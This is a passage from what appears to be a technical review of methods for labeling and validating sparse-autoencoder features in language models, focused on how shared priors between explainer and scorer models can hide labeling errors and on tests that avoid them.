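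All the trained explainers in Li and colleagues' comparison learned from the same Neuronpedia labels. Any systematic error in those labels would affect both the self-explainer and Qwen, so comparing their scores can't reveal it. The simulator also learned from these labels, so it may interpret a word such as "established" as loosely as they use it, which would raise the scores of explainers that do the same.

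Generation scoring has a similar weakness because it tests a label only on texts that a model writes from that label, and these are likely to contain familiar examples. A model asked to write texts about "established medical facts" will probably mention smoking and lung cancer before an obscure finding about kidneys. The feature for often-repeated claims will therefore be active on nearly all of the texts, and the wrong label will get an excellent score.

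### What the bias vector learns

The bias vector is the same for every feature, but on one collection of SAE features, adding it reduced the adapter's loss from 4.54 to 1.79, about 85 per cent of the best adapter's improvement. Pepper and colleagues call the bias a default interpretation prior. When they gave the adapter a vector of zeros, so that the model received only the bias, the model wrote generic descriptions like those in the training labels.

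The loss measures how well the model predicts the exact words of the training labels, and much of that depends on style, so the 85 per cent figure doesn't show that 85 per cent of the labels' content is unrelated to the feature. When the researchers trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, its descriptions were in capitals and still accurate. The bias is the same for every feature and can't distinguish one from another, so high scores on individual features must depend on the feature's own vector. The bias may also move that vector into a range that the model can read, which would account for some of the 85 per cent.

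The adapters also worked on material unlike their training data. One adapter, trained only on vectors for Wikipedia topics, scored 39 and 47 per cent in generation on the two collections of SAE features, compared with 30 and 36 per cent without an adapter. This improvement is unlikely to come from imitating the usual style of feature labels, because the adapter's training data contained none.

Even so, the bias is the most concrete example so far of how a labeler's habits can pass into another model. If the training labels systematically favor familiar topics, that preference could well show up in the bias, but nobody seems to have tested for it.

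In another experiment, the bias and the model's own knowledge are harder to separate. The subject completed the sentence "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. With an adapter applied to the subject's activations, the explanations named the missing person or thing in 455 of 500 such cases, compared with 282 without the adapter. This suggests that the subject represents Plato internally before it answers "Athens". However, the experiment used only questions for which the model could name the intermediate answer when asked, so the model could have supplied "Plato" from memory, as with Jeff Bezos in the Patchscopes example.

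The researchers also tried linear probes, which convert an activation into a numerical summary of a topic and store no facts about authors. The probes found the intermediate answer in 86 per cent of cases, so some of the information probably was in the activations. But a summary of *The Republic* would also resemble one of Plato, and both methods had many chances to succeed because they were tried at every layer and word. In the cases where both versions of self-description succeeded at least once, only about 4 per cent of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the answer.

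Using the same model in both roles also makes the effect of size hard to interpret. Among Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, larger models described their own topic vectors better, and this ability improved faster with size than their ability to describe the topics when asked directly. Pepper and colleagues see this as a reason to try the method on frontier models. Larger models might be better at reading vectors, or their vectors might be easier to read. Only an experiment that varied the explainer and the subject separately could distinguish these two explanations.

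### Two explainers that read the same snippets

Van der Ben and colleagues compared explainers in the ordinary pipeline. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini labeled the same features from the same ten snippets, and the researchers measured how far the scores agreed. Their measure is the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

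where the first variance is between features and the second is between scores for the same feature. A value near 1 means that a feature gets much the same score whichever explainer labels it. A value near 0 means that its score with one explainer is no guide to its score with the other.

They repeated the measurement after changing the wording of the label, the collection of texts, or the random sample of active texts. Besides simulation and detection, they used fuzzing and purity. In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the right words in a text are marked as active. Purity tests whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that fit its label. Each cell in the table gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

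| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Sample of active texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |

The choice of explainer mattered much less than the choice of texts on every measure except fuzzing, which was unreliable throughout. In a separate breakdown, the explainer accounted for 5 to 11 per cent of the variance, depending on the measure and the subject model. The collection and sample of texts together accounted for more than 80 per cent on the simulation and purity measures.

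Much of that instability comes from the test, not the labels. For one feature, five samples of texts led to almost identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Even the average over all Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five samples. Swapping the explainer changed the average only from 0.74 to 0.75. A comparison of related and unrelated explainers therefore has to test both on the same texts, because a difference in texts could easily hide an effect or create a false one.

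The agreement between explainers on detection suggests that the scores are repeatable. It is much weaker evidence that the labels are right, since two explainers that make the same mistake also agree. Some of the agreement also comes from the test texts and scorer, which were the same for both sets of labels, rather than from the explainers. For example, a feature that is active only on computer code is easy to predict from almost any reasonable label.

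The scorer was Gemini Flash, so it graded both its own labels and GPT-4o mini's. (One passage in the paper says the scorer was a different model from the explainers, but the detailed description names Gemini Flash.) The Pythia averages show no obvious sign of bias towards its own labels. In simulation, Gemini Flash's labels scored 0.740 and GPT-4o mini's 0.753, while in detection Gemini Flash's scored slightly higher, at 0.643 to 0.637. But if GPT-4o mini's labels were better, a modest bias towards Gemini Flash's could have hidden the difference. Having GPT-4o mini score both sets as well would show whether labels score higher when the model that wrote them also grades them.

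The study also provides little evidence about relatedness, since neither explainer has a known close connection to Pythia or to Apertus, a Swiss multilingual model. To compare the labels, the researchers converted each one into a vector that summarises its meaning and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The two explainers' labels for the same feature had an average similarity of 0.85 for Pythia and 0.84 for Apertus. When a single explainer labelled a feature from different samples, the labels were slightly more alike, at 0.89 and 0.88. Deliberate paraphrases scored about 0.95.

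Changing the explainer altered the labels somewhat more than giving the same explainer new snippets did. The measure is too coarse to show whether the differences involve the kind of mistake a shared prior would produce. For example, "established medical facts" and "often-repeated health claims" would probably count as similar because both are short phrases about common statements on health, but only the second tells a reader that the feature is also active on myths.

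## Tests against answers that do not come from a language model

Swapping one explainer for another can't reveal a mistake that both make. To find it, researchers need to compare the labels with answers that don't come from a language model.

Testing a label takes three steps: choosing test texts, working out what the label predicts for each text, and finding out what the feature does. In ordinary scoring, the last step uses the subject model's measured activations, but a language model works out the predictions and sometimes also writes the texts. A test avoids the influence of a shared prior only to the extent that its result doesn't depend on that language model's judgment.

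Researchers have tested feature labels using rules known in advance, untrained networks, direct changes to a feature, and descriptions read from the model's weights. Most of these tests still rely partly on a language model.

### Rules known in advance

Researchers can be sure of the right answer if they build the thing that the explainer has to describe. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions and had language models describe them. The models could run a function on inputs of their choice but couldn't read its code. A thousand functions worked on numbers and a thousand on strings of letters. The others imitated parts of a language model by responding to a topic such as plants or matching countries to their capitals.

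For functions on numbers and strings, the model under test also wrote a program to reproduce the function. The researchers compared this program's output with the original's, so no language model judged the result. The best system failed to adequately describe 48 per cent of all the functions. Descriptions tended to get the overall behavior right but miss local details. These results are for 2023 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

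Some functions followed a familiar rule with an odd exception, such as returning a country's capital unless the country was in Asia. An explainer that described this function as "country to capital" may have made a projection error, reporting the usual rule in place of the unusual one, or it may have missed the exception. About a quarter of the world's countries are in Asia, so five countries chosen at random have a 24 per cent chance ($0.75^5$) of including none from there. Projection would be more likely if the explainer tried Japan, got no capital, and still reported the usual rule. The overall failure rate combines these cases, and no published benchmark seems to count them separately.

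A language model, Vicuna-13B, also helped to define the right answers. It ran the functions for topics and facts, so its scores determined what counted as belonging to a topic. The researchers checked these scores against words that people had chosen for each topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, Vicuna's average score was 0.85 for these words and 0.08 for words from other topics.

Another language model judged the written descriptions. It received a description and three input–output pairs, such as "Germany → Berlin", "Germany → Europe" and "ruby → red", and had to pick the pair that came from the function. "Country to capital" would pass this test even if the function made an exception for Asia, so the researchers separately required descriptions of such functions to mention any region where the rule changes.

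In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each on its own randomly generated rule. These rules determined the models' decisions, whereas PersonaQA had planted facts about invented people. In one scenario, the model is given ten details about a car, such as its price, color and number of seats, and outputs whether to buy it. The rule depends on one to four of these details, chosen at random, so it need not match what a buyer would care about.

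The researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and it wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 further cases, and the researchers compared its predictions with the model's real decisions. The table gives the results for models not trained to explain themselves.

| Source of the predictions | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ten decisions only | 75.0% |
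| GPT-5.1, with labels of relevant SAE features | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.1, with gradients (how strongly each detail affects the output) | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.1, with relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% |
| A program that searches for rules consistent with the ten decisions | 77.1% |

The feature labels didn't help, but wrong labels may not be the reason. When Zhong and colleagues added up the activity of features whose labels mentioned a detail, the total barely depended on whether that detail mattered to the rule. An accurately labeled price feature can be active whenever a text mentions a price, whether or not the price affects the decision. The SAEs also came from a public collection trained on the original Gemma, so they may have had no feature for a rule that the model learned later.

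The program knew nothing about cars, yet it did about two points better than GPT-5.1 with the same ten decisions. That gap is within the margin of error, and the program had the advantage of searching only for the kind of rule that the researchers had planted, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-5.1's expectations about sensible purchases got in its way. A better test could use the same models to check whether GPT-5.1 wrongly names price more often than color when neither matters. If it does, it is probably relying on what usually matters to buyers.

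### Networks that have learned nothing

An explainer that reads its own concepts into features might do so even when the subject model has no concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

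On the largest model, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained version. The trained version's lead was clearer in small models, and an earlier experiment on single-layer models also found a clear difference.

The features of the random networks were mostly active on only one or a few words. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "rhubarb". The label "the word rhubarb" is then correct, and its good score is not evidence that the explainer was making things up.

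Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, so that features could no longer track words. The scores fell to near chance. This is reassuring because the same Llama model wrote and scored the labels, and if that alone could produce good scores, it should have done so here. But the control contained hardly any pattern to describe, so it can't show whether the model would misdescribe a real pattern when writing a label and then make the same mistake when scoring it.

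Much of what labels describe is therefore already in the text. Most words are rare and have fairly distinct meanings, and a random network passes this structure on to the SAE. Heap and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment on chess games, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the way words are.

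A high average score is weak evidence that the features reflect anything the subject model learned. The trained and random networks did differ, but the scores did not capture how. Features in later layers of the trained models tended to be active on a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks stayed tied to particular words in every layer.

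Researchers could also use random networks to look for projection directly. Suppose a feature of such a network is active on three unrelated words that happened to appear in medical articles in the sample, and the explainer labels it "medical research". The network has learned nothing about medicine, so the concept must have come from the explainer and the choice of snippets. Counting such labels would show how often explainers add a concept the subject can't have learned.

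### Changing a feature and reading the output

A label based on texts that activate a feature describes what switches the feature on. People often read it as a description of what the feature does. Researchers can test what a feature does by changing its activation. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the neurons OpenAI had labeled with GPT-4 lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their labels, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025).

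Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that was active mainly on texts about business and financial competition. Amplifying it, however, made the model more likely to write about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes war as a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The texts alone would give an explainer no basis for mentioning war.

To test labels in this way, the researchers amplified a feature while the subject continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge, GPT-4o mini, received the label and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right for about 49 per cent of labels made from active texts. If it either recognised the effect or guessed at random, the share $x$ that it recognised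 follows from

$$x + \frac{1-x}{3} = 0.49$$

which gives about 0.24. On this assumption, only about a quarter of the labels were informative about what the feature did to the output.

The researchers also made labels from each feature's effect on the model's output. One method compares the feature's vector with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token, and lists the tokens that the feature promotes most. Another amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turned each list into a label. These labels scored higher on the output test, 55 to 57 per cent for the same features, but were usually worse at predicting which texts would activate the feature. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

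A label can describe a feature's inputs correctly and still fail the output test, so a failure isn't necessarily a projection error. Good input scores don't predict good output scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several measures based on texts that activate a feature correlated negatively with one based on intervention.

This experiment used language models at nearly every stage. GPT-4o mini wrote the output-based labels and judged the steered texts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the texts for the input test. Only the changes in the subject model's activations and outputs were measured without another model's judgment.

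The output test would also be of little use for the imaginary health feature. Amplifying the feature would probably fill the subject's writing with confident claims about health. If the other two sets of texts were about football and computer code, the judge would pick the health texts whether the label was "established medical facts" or "often-repeated health claims". The test would need a doctor to check whether the claims were true, or a comparison feature that also produced health claims.

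### Agents that try to refute a label

Most pipelines write a label once and then score it. Some newer systems instead use a language model as an agent that writes new texts to test a label, measures the subject's response and revises the label.

In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reads ten texts that activate a feature and proposes four explanations of it. It writes a test text for each explanation, runs the text through the subject model and uses the measured activation to accept, reject or revise the explanation. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, the ordinary pipeline gave the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When GPT-5 tested "won't" and "don't", the feature stayed inactive, and it was active only on "can't".

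This kind of test can correct a shared prior. "Contractions with n't" is the obvious category for any English speaker or language model, so an explainer and a scorer could easily agree on it. The activation measured on "won't" refuted it, and that measurement did not depend on GPT-5's prior.

Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with ordinary ones, also written by GPT-5, on ten features from each of 12 layers in three models. The average generation score over the 12 layers, counting only strong activations, was 30 per cent for ordinary labels and 59 per cent for the agent's. Simulation scores improved much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

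The measure that improved most favors very narrow labels. A label that names one exact word will lead to texts containing that word, so it scores well even if the feature also responds to many other words. The agent also writes texts that should leave the feature inactive, but this measure doesn't use them.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents, described earlier, test each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. They then rank competing labels by their average position on seven measures. Four of these depend on a language model's judgment, one on how closely the label's wording resembles the texts, and only two on measured activity alone.

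The judgments can therefore outweigh the measurements. Suppose one label comes first on the four judged measures and a rival comes first on the other three. With two candidates, their average ranks are

$$\frac{4\times1+3\times2}{7}=1.43 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4\times2+3\times1}{7}=1.57$$

so the first label wins even though the rival predicts the feature's activity better. If the judging model favors familiar labels, a revision could win for that reason.

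A more basic limit is that an agent tests only the distinctions it comes up with. It had an obvious reason to try "won't", because every English speaker knows the other contractions. With the label "established medical facts", it might well write invented falsehoods such as "carrots cure deafness" as texts that should leave the feature inactive. The health feature would be inactive on them because nobody repeats them, so the wrong label would pass. An agent that treats the sugar myth as true would count the feature's activity on that myth as support for the label.

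### Descriptions read from the weights

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced WeightLens, a method that uses no explainer. It works on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use a small number of active features to approximate the computation of part of a layer rather than to rebuild activations.

Each feature has a vector $f_{enc}$ that determines what switches it on, and the model has a vector $e_t$ for every token in its vocabulary. The method computes

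$$s_t = e_t \cdot f_{enc}$$

for each token and keeps those whose scores are far above the rest, by at least four standard deviations. It adds tokens from strongly connected features in earlier layers, because these can activate the feature indirectly. Then it runs each candidate token through the model and discards those that don't activate the feature. The remaining words, reduced to their dictionary forms, are the description.

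No other model's prior can influence a description made this way. The method produced a confirmed description for 59 per cent of features in GPT-2, 33 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. It works only for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. Ordinary labels also scored worse on the features it couldn't describe.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues did rely on a language model to compare the word lists with ordinary labels. The model wrote texts from each description and judged whether other texts fitted that description. The word lists did as well as ordinary labels or better at producing texts that activated the feature. Ordinary labels did better on a measure of whether the feature was active only on texts that fitted the description, possibly because many features depend on context that a word list leaves out. Scores changed little when GPT-4o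 mini rewrote the lists as short descriptions.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied a similar approach to ordinary SAEs. For each feature, they found the ten tokens that its vector promotes most, then used three numerical criteria to decide whether these formed a coherent group: similar spelling, similar vectors within the model, and an effect concentrated on few tokens. The tokens for one feature that passed included "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

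About a quarter of features in the two Gemma 2 models passed all three criteria. That figure depends heavily on the cutoffs. The researchers set them at the median for a layer about two thirds of the way through each model, so half of the features at that layer pass each criterion. The share of that layer's features passing all three would be 12.5 per cent if the criteria were independent and 50 per cent if they always agreed.

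Liu and Deng then switched off features that had passed and measured the effect on the score of the token each one promoted most. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, the effect was larger for the feature that had passed the criteria than for a comparable one that had failed. This confirms that the effect occurs when the model is actually run, but a large difference was expected. They had picked each token because the feature's vector pointed towards it, so removing that vector should change the token's score.

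In the study, the language model Llama 3 70B judged whether the tokens in a list belonged together, but the classification of features would have been the same without its judgments. They agreed well with the numerical criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

However, a person or a language model still has to interpret the lists. One list contained "positive", "favorable", "triumphant" and "prosperous", which could suggest good news, approval or success. A person choosing among these also relies on a prior, and a language model would reintroduce the prior that the method was meant to avoid. A list for the health feature might contain "doctor", "cancer" and "vitamin", which would fit both candidate labels, because single words can't show whether a sentence states a fact or a popular claim.

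### A test for the health-claims label

The test texts can expose the wrong label only if they vary truth and repetition independently. Almost every health claim shown to the explainer is both true and often repeated, which is why "established medical facts" looks right. A fair test also needs claims that are true but rarely repeated, false but often repeated, and false and rarely repeated.

| Claim | Prediction from "established medical facts" | Prediction from "often-repeated health claims" | Imaginary feature |
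|---|---|---|---|
| True and often repeated | Active | Active | Active |
| False but often repeated | Inactive | Active | Active |
| True but rarely repeated | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| False and rarely repeated | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the labels.

People can determine both properties without a language model. Doctors can use published reviews of the medical evidence to establish whether each claim is true. Researchers can count how often people repeat it by searching the subject's training text, which is public for some models, including Pythia and OLMo. A language model could still draft the sentences, as long as a person checked that each one stated the intended claim. Whatever that model had learned about sugar would then have no effect on the result.

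The verdict is simple arithmetic. Let $a$ be the percentage of texts in a row on which the feature is active, with T for true, F for false, C for common and R for rare. Then

$$\text{effect of repetition} = \frac{(a_{TC}+a_{FC})-(a_{TR}+a_{FR})}{2}$$

$$\text{effect of truth} = \frac{(a_{TC}+a_{TR})-(a_{FC}+a_{FR})}{2}$$

If the feature is active on 95 per cent of common truths, 90 per cent of common myths, 10 per cent of rare truths and 5 per cent of rare falsehoods, repetition raises the activation rate by an average of 85 percentage points and truth raises it by 5. The label "established medical facts" would then be clearly wrong. If both properties raised the rate substantially, a label that named only one of them would be inadequate.

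The popular and rare claims also need to be similar in other ways. Obscure findings tend to contain technical words, so a feature that is inactive on a sentence about kidney function may just not respond to that vocabulary. Researchers could reduce this problem by pairing each popular claim with a rare one about the same food or illness, in equally plain words. Tone is harder to separate from repetition. People usually state popular health claims flatly and research findings with qualifications, so the feature might respond to confident phrasing rather than to how often a claim is repeated. Researchers would have to think of that possibility and write the same claims in both styles to test it.
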